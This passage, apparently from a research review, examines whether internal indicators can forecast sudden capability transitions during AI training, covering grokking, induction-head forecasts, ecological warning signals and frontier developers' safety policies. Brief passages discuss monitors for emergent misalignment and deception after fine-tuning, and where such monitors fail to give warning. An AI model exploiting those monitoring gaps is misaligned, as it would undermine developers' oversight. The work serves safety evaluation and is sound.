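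The method also assumes that the new run comes from the same pool as the calibration runs. New seeds at the same settings satisfy this, but a new learning rate may not, in which case the 90% guarantee no longer applies. Because the calibration runs all had a transition, the interval does not account for false alarms. If 40% of alarms are followed by a transition and the intervals contain 90% of those transitions, only 36% of the intervals issued will contain one.

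### The rivals an indicator must beat

The simplest rival is the average transition time. *ILDR* reports that its alarm preceded grokking in all eight seeds of one experiment, by 950 steps on average. The eight networks grokked between steps 4,200 and 5,900. An alarm set to go off at step 4,100, whatever the network was doing, would also have preceded grokking every time, by 1,000 steps on average. (It takes hindsight to pick 4,100.)

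Forecast error is a better measure than lead time of how much an indicator reveals about an individual network. A new calculation from the published steps predicts each network's grokking time from the other seven. Using the average grokking time of those seven as the forecast gives an average error of 400 steps. Adding their average lead to the step of the network's own ILDR alarm reduces the error to 243. The indicator therefore carries some information about the individual network, though much less than the early alarms in all eight networks suggest. The study had no control runs, so a comparable calculation for false alarms isn't possible.

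Wang and colleagues' residual does badly in the same comparison. At a weight decay of 1, the transition times had a standard deviation of 361 steps, while the five lead times implied by their figures have a standard deviation of about 1,090. Predicting the average transition time would have been more accurate than using the alarm. However, the residual raised no alarm in half of the controls, whereas an alarm set at a fixed step would go off in all of them.

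An indicator that needs access to the network's internals also has to improve on the loss curve. Howe found that the best possible threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, ranked his language models by transition time as accurately as his internal indicator did. But a ranking score doesn't measure lead time, and the threshold's median lead was 50 steps, against 975 for the indicator.

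On a shared set of 22 runs, Wang and colleagues found that the total weight norm told runs apart with an AUROC of 0.98, while the largest residual in each run scored 0.41, which is worse than chance. But the weight-decay leak may have inflated the norm's score. When they set each indicator's threshold on one group of seeds and tested it on another, the residual detected three of four transitions, with a median lead of 274 steps, and the norm never triggered an alarm.

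In *ILDR*, the norm's alarms came 450 steps late on average. The alarm was set to go off only when the norm had fallen to 75% of its value at step 3,000, a threshold chosen in a preliminary trial on a single seed. Requiring a smaller fall would have set off the alarm sooner, and a well-chosen level could plausibly work, since in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* networks with the same task and weight decay grokked at nearly the same norm. Researchers should therefore tune every rival indicator's threshold on the same first batch of runs as the new indicator's, with the same number of attempts, and freeze them all at the same time.

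## A worked study of forecasting induction heads

Howe's 2026 preprint is the closest match so far to the full design. Howe, an independent author working alone, trained his networks on a single consumer graphics card. The preprint has no known peer review or replication by others.

In the first half of the study, Howe looked for an alarm that would forecast grokking and mostly failed. In the second half, he forecast the formation of induction heads in small language models much more successfully. Before each stage he wrote down "kill criteria", results that would require him to give up a claim. Four were met, three of them in the grokking half.

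### The grokking runs

The first half covers 466 runs. Howe needed networks that grokked at widely different times and others that looked similar but never grokked, and he had already developed ways to make both. In a companion paper, *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), he trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with an extra loss term that pulled together the network's internal representations of examples in the same group, and he varied the grouping.

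In some runs, he grouped examples that had the same answer, a + b. In others he grouped examples that had the same a − b, which is the wrong answer but relies on the same kind of features. In a third set he assigned the groups at random. He also trained networks without the extra term and rescaled their weights during training so that the total weight norm matched that of a run from the first set at every epoch.

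| Training | Runs that grokked within 50,000 epochs | Earliest grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 | epoch 5,500 |
| Grouped by a + b | 22 of 30 | epoch 2,000 |
| Grouped by a − b | 14 of 15 | epoch 12,950 |
| Grouped at random | 0 of 20 | none |
| Ordinary, with a copied weight norm | 0 of 15 | none |

The copied norms are a good test of alarms that use only the total weight norm. One network was given the norms of another that had grokked at epoch 9,800, but it never grokked itself. Such an alarm would go off at the same epoch in both networks, whatever its threshold. The random groups put the network under the same extra pressure as the true groups, so an indicator that responds to the pressure will rise in both. Howe's label-free probe, which gave 34,200 steps of apparent warning, had a fault of this kind. In *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, Howe (2026) ran 188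 more networks to find out which properties make an added grouping effective.

Howe reports in the first companion paper that suitable internal structure formed before generalization, and predicted it, in all 95 runs. Only 51 of those runs generalized (counting five trained with a method that speeds up grokking), so for the other 44 the claim can only mean that the structure failed to form. Two of his three measures couldn't have served as warnings. One compares the network's representations with those it has after grokking, which don't exist beforehand. Another uses the correct answers to held-out examples, which are also used to date the transition. The third, the concentration of the number table on its eight strongest frequencies, avoids both problems.

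When Howe scored alarms as forecasts and capped false alarms at 5%, none passed on the arithmetic tasks, because the trap runs gave stronger signals than the runs that grokked. If the indicator peaks at 10 in networks that grok and at 14 in the traps (invented numbers), any threshold high enough to prevent false alarms on the traps also misses every network that groks. Thresholds he fitted in one training regime worked there but failed in another domain. The only alarms he found that could be expected to keep working after a change in training were those built from the known steps of the mechanism, and induction heads have such steps.

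### The previous-token head as an alarm

Howe used the formation of the previous-token head as his alarm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment that supports the claim that the induction head depends on it. The experimenters built the previous-token information into the attention calculation from the start, and the induction circuit could then form in a single layer. The same change could also make the alarm miss a transition, because a model given this information might learn to copy without ever forming a previous-token head.

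Howe's 30 seeds at the main configuration made the transition between steps 5,650 and 7,400. This range is narrow, as expected from the three-seed checks by Aoyama and colleagues, and it only just exceeded the minimum spread Howe had set beforehand. Aoyama and colleagues' formula, which is based on batch and context size, predicts the same transition step for all 30 networks, so any information about which will be early has to come from the networks themselves.

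The previous-token head gave a good deal of it. Howe compared the order in which the alarms went off with the order of the transitions, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a network's places in the two orders, and n is the number of networks. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0. Howe's value was 0.977. With 30 networks, the squared differences then sum to about 103, so a network's places in the two orders typically differed by about two.

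The training-loss threshold that tied with the internal indicator on rank correlation gave a median lead of only 50 steps, against the indicator's 975. Howe had registered rank correlation as his measure of success, and he lists that choice as a failure because an alarm that goes off only as the transition begins can still score well on it. He decided to compare lead times after seeing the tie, and he used the loss threshold that ranked the networks best. A higher threshold would have given more warning but been less accurate by an unknown amount.

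A fixed alarm at step 5,600 would also have preceded all 30 transitions, by roughly 900 steps in a typical run. But it would not indicate which network will transition first, and it would go off in all 15 blocked runs, where Howe's alarm did not.

### Three blind tests

Howe set the forecast and its conformal interval on 15 of the seeds and checked them on the other 15. He then froze the rule and trained new models at two configurations that he had not used to set it. A third blind test, at a new learning rate, used a revised rule. The last column gives the lowest true coverage compatible with each result at 95% confidence. When all n runs succeed, this is 0.05^(1/n).

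| Test | Transitions inside the interval | Lowest compatible coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds, same configuration | 15 of 15 | 82% |
| First blind test | 10 of 10 | 74% |
| Second blind test | 9 of 10 | 61% |
| Third blind test, revised rule | 5 of 5 | 55% |

All four results fit a true coverage of 90%, but tests this small could easily miss a serious shortfall. An interval that contained the transition only 55% of the time would still pass the third test once in 20 attempts. Howe also acknowledges that the seeds in the first row were not blind.

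The first two blind tests were easier than they look because, as Howe later found, the new settings had left the time to transition roughly unchanged. A forecast of "975 steps after the alarm" therefore still worked. A forecast that ignored the network and repeated the range seen at the main configuration might also have passed. A hard test needs a new configuration that moves the transition well outside the old range.

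### The trap language

In Howe's first artificial language, the odds of the next token depended only on the current token, except in repeated passages. In his second, the trap language, they depended on the last two tokens. For example, "a b" might usually be followed by "c", and "e b" by "d". A model of such a language predicts better if each position carries a record of the token before it, even when no passage repeats.

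The test took more than one attempt to build. One version was unlearnable, so training gave the model no incentive to form the induction head. In another, the model had so much else to learn that induction did not appear within the training budget. In the version that worked, the simple alarm went off in all ten blocked runs. Howe had designed the test to make his own rule fail and had preregistered it.

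His repair was a combined alarm that goes off only when, at the same reading, the previous-token head has formed and a graded score of the model's behaviour shows progress. Each signal alone gave false alarms in at least one setting. The combined alarm gave none in either language, and in the trap language it put the transitions in exactly the right order.

A score of the model's behaviour is close to the capability itself, so the combined alarm could be detecting the start of the transition. The timing is evidence against this. Across 80 runs from both languages, even the latest alarm came with about 10% of the time to transition left.

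The upper bound of about 9% on the combined alarm's false-alarm rate, based on 33 blocked runs in which it did not go off, may be too low. Howe says the combined alarm came out of the failed test. If he got the idea from the ten trap runs, they can't also test it, and the other 23 runs give a bound of 12%. The trap runs alone give a bound of 26%, and they matter most because a large model will usually have several uses for any component. Howe notes that he has not explored other kinds of trap.

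### From a fixed delay to a proportion

Howe next asked why the delay between alarm and transition had stayed near 975 steps. Halving the learning rate multiplied the delay by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. Those changes would lengthen a 975-step delay to about 2,210 and 2,290 steps respectively, so the old forecast would have been more than 1,200 steps too early. He had hoped to find one setting that controlled the delay, but both did, which met his fourth kill criterion.

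He then looked back over the 80 runs that had a usable alarm and found that the alarm came at a fairly constant share of the time to transition. The median was 0.843, the middle half of the runs lay between 0.825 and 0.865, and the extremes were 0.739 and 0.898. Dividing 1 by 0.843 gives the revised forecast:

transition step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

Howe fixed an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, then tested it on the third new configuration. Those limits are almost exactly 1/0.898 and 1/0.739, so the interval is the full range of the 80 earlier runs. A new run from the same pool would fall outside it only about one time in 40. All five new runs fell inside, as expected unless the new learning rate changed the proportion a great deal. The five ratios are better evidence than the coverage because they lay between 1.160 and 1.226, close to the forecast and spanning only about a quarter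 of the interval's width.

The wide interval limits how much an experimenter can learn from the rule. For an alarm at step 5,500, the rule forecasts a transition at step 6,545, with an interval from 6,105 to 7,480. Every transition at the main configuration came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so the interval covers about three-quarters of the range that was already known. The rule is more useful at an unfamiliar configuration, where nobody knows the range.

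In Howe's runs, the alarm may also beat a forecast from the training settings. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues implies that halving the batch size delays the transition by a factor of 1.29. If the alarm stayed near 84% of the way to the transition, a delay 2.35 times as long means the transition came about 2.35 times as late. However, Aoyama's formula describes models trained on web text, so a fair comparison would use a similar formula fitted to Howe's runs.

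Howe calls the constant proportion unexplained and suggests that parts of the model compete for the gradient. The proportion could also be constant because a lower learning rate slows all of training, which would delay every milestone by the same factor and leave the ratio between any two unchanged. The step at which the loss first falls by a third, for example, might keep a constant ratio to the transition too. Checking a few unrelated milestones in the same 80 runs would show whether the constant ratio is specific to the previous-token head, and would take no new training.

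### Public models

Howe also examined saved checkpoints from three families of openly released language models, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2. He gives the number of checkpoint series as seven in his summary but five in his list of data. In all three families, the previous-token head formed before induction. The clearest case is an OLMo-2 checkpoint at a billion tokens, where the head had formed but the capability was still absent. All three families learn to copy, so they provide no control runs for estimating a false-alarm rate.

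Pythia's checkpoints don't test the proportion well either, because they jump from step 512 to step 1,000. If a transition came at step 900, an alarm at 84% of the way there would come at about step 760, between the same two checkpoints. Both of Howe's registered expectations for Pythia failed. The head formed earlier than he had predicted, and the training loss was a stronger rival than he had expected.

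Results were less tidy in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), which examined ten checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion active weights.

| Model | Three strong induction heads | Thirty previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | about 6 billion tokens | about 6 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 117 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 20 billion |

The previous-token milestone doesn't come first in any of them, and in OLMo it comes much later. This doesn't contradict Howe, because Xu's milestone requires thirty heads and one may be enough to start the circuit. The checkpoints are also far apart. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, when both previous-token and induction heads were already present. Xu's main grid has no Pythia checkpoints between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, but a separate measurement at 2.1 billion found a head already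 far above the threshold for induction. Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only family with early enough checkpoints for this purpose.

Xu also found that the heads that perform induction when it first appears mostly differ from those that perform it at the end of training. The two sets share only about a third of their combined members, and OLMoE's two strongest early heads had lost the pattern almost completely by the end. An alarm or transition date based on a single head could therefore be wrong, so an experimenter should use the strongest head at each checkpoint instead. The ability itself can also fade. Howe reports that the smallest Pythia model he examined, with 70 million weights, lost some of its induction late in training.

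### Which conclusions survive

The failures are the most secure results. An alarm that goes off in ten of ten blocked runs has a false-alarm rate of at least 74% at 95% confidence, and a delay that more than doubles is hard to attribute to chance. Both results also went against the rule that Howe was trying to establish. They support the general conclusions that a precursor can form for reasons unrelated to the capability, and that a delay measured in steps may hold only while training speed stays the same.

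The forecast of individual networks at the main configuration also looks sound. The predicted ranking is close to the actual one, the forecast gives much more warning than the loss threshold does, and 24 of the 25 transitions in the blind tests fell inside their predicted intervals. The main reservation is that Howe did every job in the blind tests himself, without an outside registry.

Howe's claim of certified false-alarm rates is too strong for 33 runs that share two languages and two ways of blocking. The proportional rule is a promising hypothesis that has passed one lenient test. All 118 models in the language-model half concern induction, so they count as a single replicate for a claim about capabilities in general. They are small enough that another group could retrain them on one similar graphics card, using seeds and learning rates that Howe did not choose.

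## What must be shown before an indicator is trusted on a frontier model

Ecologists have already tried to use warning signals outside the laboratory. The signals work consistently in simulated systems but have few examples of success in nature. To find out why, O'Brien and colleagues studied long monitoring records of plankton from nine lakes, including Windermere in England and Lake Kinneret in Israel.

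### Warning signals in real lakes

O'Brien and colleagues treated the phytoplankton (drifting algae) and zooplankton (tiny animals) in each lake separately, which gave 18 groups. Many changed abruptly at some point, but the researchers counted a change as a critical transition, the type that critical slowing down should precede, only if three signs agreed. The record had to break at some date, the relationship between plankton and conditions such as temperature and phosphorus had to break too, and the densities had to fall into two clusters. Only four groups qualified. The researchers then cut off the records before any transition, which left 44 that led up to one and 242 that did not, with a median length of 17 years.

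A study of lakes tested five warning methods, giving each the data cleaning that worked best on the lakes with transitions. Even with this advantage, the best method, which combined data from several species, was right about 59% of the time on monthly data (95% interval 38% to 77%) and 71% on yearly data (47% to 87%). Both intervals are wide enough that the method may have done no better than guessing. A common single-species method was right only 29% of the time on yearly data.

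EWSNet, a machine-learning model trained to recognize tipping points, shows how a high detection rate can mislead. One version flagged 92% of the monthly records that led to a transition, but also 80% of those that did not. With 44 transitions among 286 records, a warning raises the probability of a transition from 15% to only 17%. On yearly data, it flagged 88% of the records that led to a transition and 94% of those that did not. A version with rescaled training data flagged almost nothing. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the version with many alarms still has merit if a missed collapse does more harm than a needless intervention. That can't be right for the yearly data, where an alarm was slightly more likely when no transition followed.

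Their main explanation is that most abrupt changes in the lakes were not of the kind the signals can detect. The algae and the animals in one lake could change in different ways, and some species show slowing while others don't. The results depended heavily on how they cleaned the data. They say their classification of the changes is a best guess, because some kinds of change look alike in a field record. The 44 records also seem to come from only four transitions, so the study is better evidence about false alarms than about detection.

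An indicator for AI could fail in the same way. On a frontier run, nobody will have confirmed beforehand that the next capability develops through the process the indicator was designed for.

### What changes at the frontier

Howe's alarm relied on the known steps by which induction heads form. For most dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network, nobody has a comparable account of their parts or the order in which those parts appear. Howe says that finding precursors for these capabilities is a job for interpretability research, and that his test can only score candidates.

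A frontier run also has no controls. Howe thinks a library of blocked runs is the most useful thing to carry over from his work, since developers can remove training data at any scale. But a blocked run at full size would take about as much compute as the real one, so in practice developers would build the library from smaller models and have to assume that the false-alarm rate stays the same as models grow.

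Training recipes also change from one model to the next, which can make an indicator fail. Howe trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and tested a forecaster that combined several measurements. On new seeds, it gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning, about 60% of the delay before the networks generalized. When he fitted it on ordinary runs alone and tested it on runs in which he had interfered with the weights or the training objective, its warning time collapsed, because the interference disturbed the measurements that had kept false alarms down. A simpler probe still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms elsewhere. Howe got the best result by combining that probe with a limit on the weight norm that he took from earlier experiments instead of fitting it, which kept 12,400 steps of warning under the changed recipe.

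Ordinary learning-rate schedules can also distort an indicator. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how fast the Pythia models' internal representations changed during training. This rate of change peaked at about step 2,000, when the learning rate reached its maximum, and then fell roughly in line with the schedule. An alarm based on it would partly reflect the learning-rate schedule.

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks trained from scratch. After that first stage, called pretraining, frontier developers fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. There is little evidence on warning signs at these later stages, and it is discouraging.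 The monitor of emergent misalignment described earlier, which followed models through fine-tuning, had a median lead time of zero.

Fine-tuning also makes it harder to say when an ability arrived. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models succeed at it. They don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that was already there. If the ability was already there, an ordinary test would date the transition too late, and an indicator that seemed to give early warning could have responded only after the ability arrived.

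A model can gain some abilities without further training. *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models lacked that knowledge, but could still use it when it appeared in their input, for example through a search tool. Connecting a search tool doesn't change the weights, so no indicator measured during training could warn of the new ability.

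Finally, if a capability grows gradually, developers can extrapolate the test score instead of waiting for an alarm. Snell and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI took abilities already visible in small models and predicted their scores in models using up to a thousand times as much compute. But developers may not know beforehand which capabilities will grow gradually.

### Whether toy results mislead

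Critics of the small-model approach can point out that researchers choose these tasks because the ability arrives suddenly and depends on one mechanism. An indicator tuned on such tasks has been tested on only the easiest cases. Its success could be like that of ecological signals in simulations, where the equations guarantee the kind of tipping point the signals detect.

I think the usual view that small models are for rejecting indicators is mostly right. If an indicator raises false alarms on a network with one mechanism, known controls and hundreds of repeats, there is little reason to trust it on a model with thousands of overlapping mechanisms and no repeats. The record so far supports this, since most candidates have failed on small models in ways that a single large run would have hidden.

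But a failure can also come from using a model that is too small. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to summaries of the weights, such as their norm and variance, from the smaller Pythia sizes. They used it to sort each checkpoint of the 410-million-weight models into one of five states. When it was fitted on models of 31, 70 or 160 million weights, the number of checkpoints in each state accounted for 96% or 97% of the variation in the larger models' final scores. When it was fitted on the 14-million-weight models, the figure was 18%, so anyone who had tried only that size would have dropped the method.

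A failure on a small model should count heavily against an indicator when the theory behind the indicator applies to that model. When the theory depends on scale, for instance because it averages over many neurons, the experimenter should test the indicator on a few larger models before rejecting it.

### A ladder of tests

Developers could build trust in an indicator in stages, each of which changes something the previous stage held fixed. The thresholds below are proposals, and developers might reasonably set them higher.

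| Stage | What is new | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Random choices only | Catches at least 27 of 30 transitions in advance, with no alarm in 59 control runs |
| New configurations | Training settings, some of which move the transition severalfold | Meets a standard fixed beforehand in at least 27 of 30 configurations, and forecasts better than the settings alone |
| New tasks | The capability and its mechanism | Succeeds on five tasks out of five, with each precursor named before the test runs exist |
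| Mid-sized language models | Natural text and up to billions of weights | Beats the loss curve, a fixed step and extrapolation from weaker models |
| Safety-relevant behaviour | A capability that would worry a developer | Warns before ordinary tests do, and stays silent in models trained without the relevant data |
| Silent use on frontier runs | Full scale and the current recipe | Sealed forecasts prove right as often as claimed over several runs |

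A rule that fails should go back to the first stage after its repair, with fresh runs.

Even the first stage is hard to pass. Wang and colleagues' rule caught four of five grokking runs on one group of seeds and none on another. Howe's rule has passed on new seeds, though with fewer runs than the table requires. On new configurations it passed several tests but had to be revised twice, once after the trap language and once after he changed the learning rate and batch size.

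Nobody seems to have passed the test on new tasks. The previous-token head is useless for forecasting modular addition, so for this test an experimenter needs to freeze the procedure for finding a precursor, not the choice of a particular component. One team could receive a task that it hasn't studied, examine a few preliminary models, name the component that should form first, and record a threshold. A second team would then train the test models.

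Each task counts as one replicate, so five successes out of five show only that the procedure works on more than 55% of similar tasks, at 95% confidence. Raising that to 80% takes 14 tasks without a failure. The ability should improve gradually on at least one of the tasks, to test whether the procedure reports a transition where there is none.

### Repeated runs of real language models

For mid-sized models, PolyPythias is the best public starting point, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Its advantages over artificial languages are that its models learn from ordinary text and develop many mechanisms besides induction. Van der Wal and colleagues cite work that found several kinds of attention head forming between 2 and 10 billion tokens into training in Pythia models of every size. An indicator could therefore be tested on several transitions in one run.

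However, the timing is regular, which favours an alarm that goes off at a fixed training step. Van der Wal and colleagues say that early changes may be too consistent to show which internal change goes with which mechanism. There are also no runs in which the transition was blocked, because every model was trained on the same collection of text.

Small models resembled larger ones in some respects. Curves tracking how well the models' representations encoded grammar and meaning during training had an average correlation of 0.99 between model sizes. The correlation is high partly because most of these curves rise early in training and then flatten, and curves with the same general shape correlate well even if they differ in detail. The largest model was also only 29 times the size of the smallest, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models.

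The two unstable runs at the largest size are a more useful test of a warning sign, because their weights began to behave differently long before their scores dropped. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of a run's 143,000 steps to predict its final scores reliably. The regression that linked states to scores also used just ten runs, two of them outliers, so most of its apparent accuracy could come from separating two bad runs from eight normal ones.

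A second source of material is the method of Snell and colleagues, which forecasts how capable a model has to be before an ability appears. They measure capability by pretraining loss, L, because models of different sizes with the same loss score about equally well. The test score stays at a floor, B, until the loss falls to a value E, and then rises in a straight line with slope A:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

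Fine-tuning on D examples makes the rise start at a higher loss, meaning in a weaker model. Snell and colleagues fit this shift with

E = k × (log D)^α + C

and then extrapolate down to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt. Take k = 0.1, α = 1 and C = 1.7 as invented values, with natural logarithms. The ability appears at a loss of 2.53 after fine-tuning on 4,000 examples and at 2.30 after 400. With five examples the formula gives 1.86, which is the forecast for a model that nobody has fine-tuned.

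The formula was fitted on partly trained models with 3 billion weights, nearly all of which scored close to chance, and checked on models with 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts fell within 0.1 of the true loss. When the stronger checkpoints were withheld to see how early a forecast could succeed, the results varied by task.

| Test | How far ahead the forecast worked, in training compute |
|---|---|
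| Exam questions (MMLU) | 4.3 times |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9 times |
| Grammatical judgement (CoLA) | 2.3 times |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times |

On the mathematics test, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, so the range is less reliable than the single figure suggests. The method's false-alarm rate is also untested. Snell and colleagues chose four tasks that larger models had already learned, so they could not have caught the method forecasting an ability that never arrives. They also predicted that the LLaMA 2 series would need about 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, for a harder programming test. They couldn't check this because the largest model in that series has 70 billion.

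This method is an alternative to a training-time indicator, since it needs no knowledge of the mechanism and a developer could apply it to checkpoints of a run in progress. If it already predicts that the ability will appear in the second half of the run, an indicator is worth having only if it narrows that range. Snell and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning will work as well for abilities that combine many skills, such as those of an AI agent, so an indicator might add more there.

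### Blocked runs for dangerous knowledge

Unlike PolyPythias, *Deep Ignorance* provides pairs of realistic models with and without knowledge of a dangerous topic. All of the models have 6.9 billion weights, share one architecture and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter that keeps this knowledge out searches each document for technical terms from a list. If it finds two or more, it either removes the document or passes it to a small classifier, which checks whether the document is about the dangerous topic. The strict version of the filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

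The team tested the models with a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge, a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They trained until the unfiltered model scored about 50%, compared with 25% for guessing. The filtered models scored much lower and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject. This resistance matters for a control run because, if a little fine-tuning had restored the knowledge, the model might have had most of it all along.

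A looser version of the filter would make a good trap run. In the last stage of training, this version replaced the removed documents with ones that contained the listed terms but that the classifier had cleared. The resulting model still trains on a good deal of ordinary biology, so an indicator that fires on it is probably responding to biology in general.

These models weren't built to test indicators. Removing 8.4% of documents surely removes some harmless science too, so an indicator could separate the two groups of models for reasons unrelated to the hazard. A proper study would also have to show that the knowledge arrives at a definite time instead of accumulating fact by fact, and it would need many runs with different random seeds. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so one such model needs about 2.3 × 10²² operations, and fifty-nine control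 runs would need about 1.3 × 10²⁴. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a reasonable speed for one high-end graphics processor, that would take more than 900,000 hours, which a large developer could afford but few universities could.

An indicator for a behaviour, such as deception after fine-tuning, needs the same arrangement. To block the behaviour, the experimenter would fine-tune on data that resembles the harmful set in subject and style but doesn't produce it. To pass, the indicator should detect the behaviour more than one checkpoint interval before the ordinary test does in most runs, which the misalignment monitor did not do.

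### What developers' warnings rest on now

Developers already use the phrase "early warning", but in a different sense. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff test a model on tasks that represent specific threats and compare the results with set levels of capability. Google also defines alert thresholds below the most serious levels. A model that reaches one may get to the dangerous level before the next full assessment. The warning is therefore based on a gap in capability and includes no estimate of when training will close it. Google says it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress is too fast for the gap to be sufficient.

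Google does its full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it checks for important changes once a round of post-training (the stages after pretraining) is complete. Its risk process can cover checkpoints throughout development, but the evidence it describes consists of test results, expert judgement and "other sources of information" about the model. Those other sources could include a quantity tracked during training, such as a weight norm or an attention score, but Google doesn't name one.

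Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on similar evidence. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report covering its evaluations of capability and behaviour and any other evidence it considered. It says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research can be met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the previous rate. A forecast could therefore count in principle, but it would concern the pace of the field, not a single training run.

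OpenAI's rules give the clearest reason to want a warning during training. A system that reaches OpenAI's High capability level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Discovering a Critical capability only once the model is finished would be too late to meet the second requirement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of that type.

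According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI also made token-level monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% more compute. Judging by the name, this monitoring checks the text that models process and produce, so it would catch bad behaviour as it happens rather than forecast a capability. Still, it shows that a developer will accept that much extra compute for continuous checks on a run. An attention score on a few test passages would need a tiny fraction of that extra compute, whereas the recovery-rate test proposed earlier would multiply the compute for training by about ten.

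Other developers work in much the same way. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, compares the policies of 12 companies and finds that most check evaluation results against capability thresholds.

### Silent use, and how much warning would remain

A developer could try an indicator on a frontier run without relying on it. A program would compute the indicator at each checkpoint and send any alarm, with its forecast, under seal to an outside party. The team in charge would continue testing as usual and see the alarms only after the run. If the team stopped training because of an alarm, nobody could tell whether the capability would have appeared. The absence of an alarm also has to be kept from influencing decisions, since the team might skip an evaluation because an untested indicator showed nothing.

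A developer that tracks several capabilities can get several forecasts from one run, but these share the same data and settings and may all fail together, so it is safer to count runs than forecasts. Five successful runs in a row would support a success rate above 55%. A developer with two major runs a year would need two and a half years to collect them, and the training recipe would probably change in that time.

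An indicator must also give enough warning to be useful. Suppose a run acquires a dangerous capability on day 60, and the indicator crosses its alarm threshold 84% of the way to the transition, as in Howe's experiments. That happens on day 50.4, which leaves 9.6 days of warning, minus any wait until the next check. Nobody has shown that the 84% figure holds for other capabilities.

| Checks | Alarm after one reading | Alarm after two readings in a row |
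|---|---|---|
| Every day | Day 51, 9 days before | Day 52, 8 days before |
| Every three days | Day 51, 9 days before | Day 54, 6 days before |
| Every week | Day 56, 4 days before | Day 63, 3 days late |

The proportion varied between 74% and 90% in Howe's runs, which would put the crossing anywhere from day 44 to day 54. The team also wouldn't know the date of the transition. Under Howe's rule, they would forecast from a crossing on day 50.4 that the transition would arrive between day 56 and day 69. Before it arrived, the developer would have to confirm the alarm with tests, decide what to do and put safeguards in place.

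For abilities that form early, an alarm would give very little notice. Induction appeared in the Pythia models at about 2.1 billion tokens. A hypothetical run that processes 15 trillion tokens in 90 days would reach that point after 18 minutes, so an alarm that fired 84% of the way there would give three minutes' notice. A larger batch would delay the transition somewhat, but the alarm would still have to run inside the training program and be able to pause it automatically.
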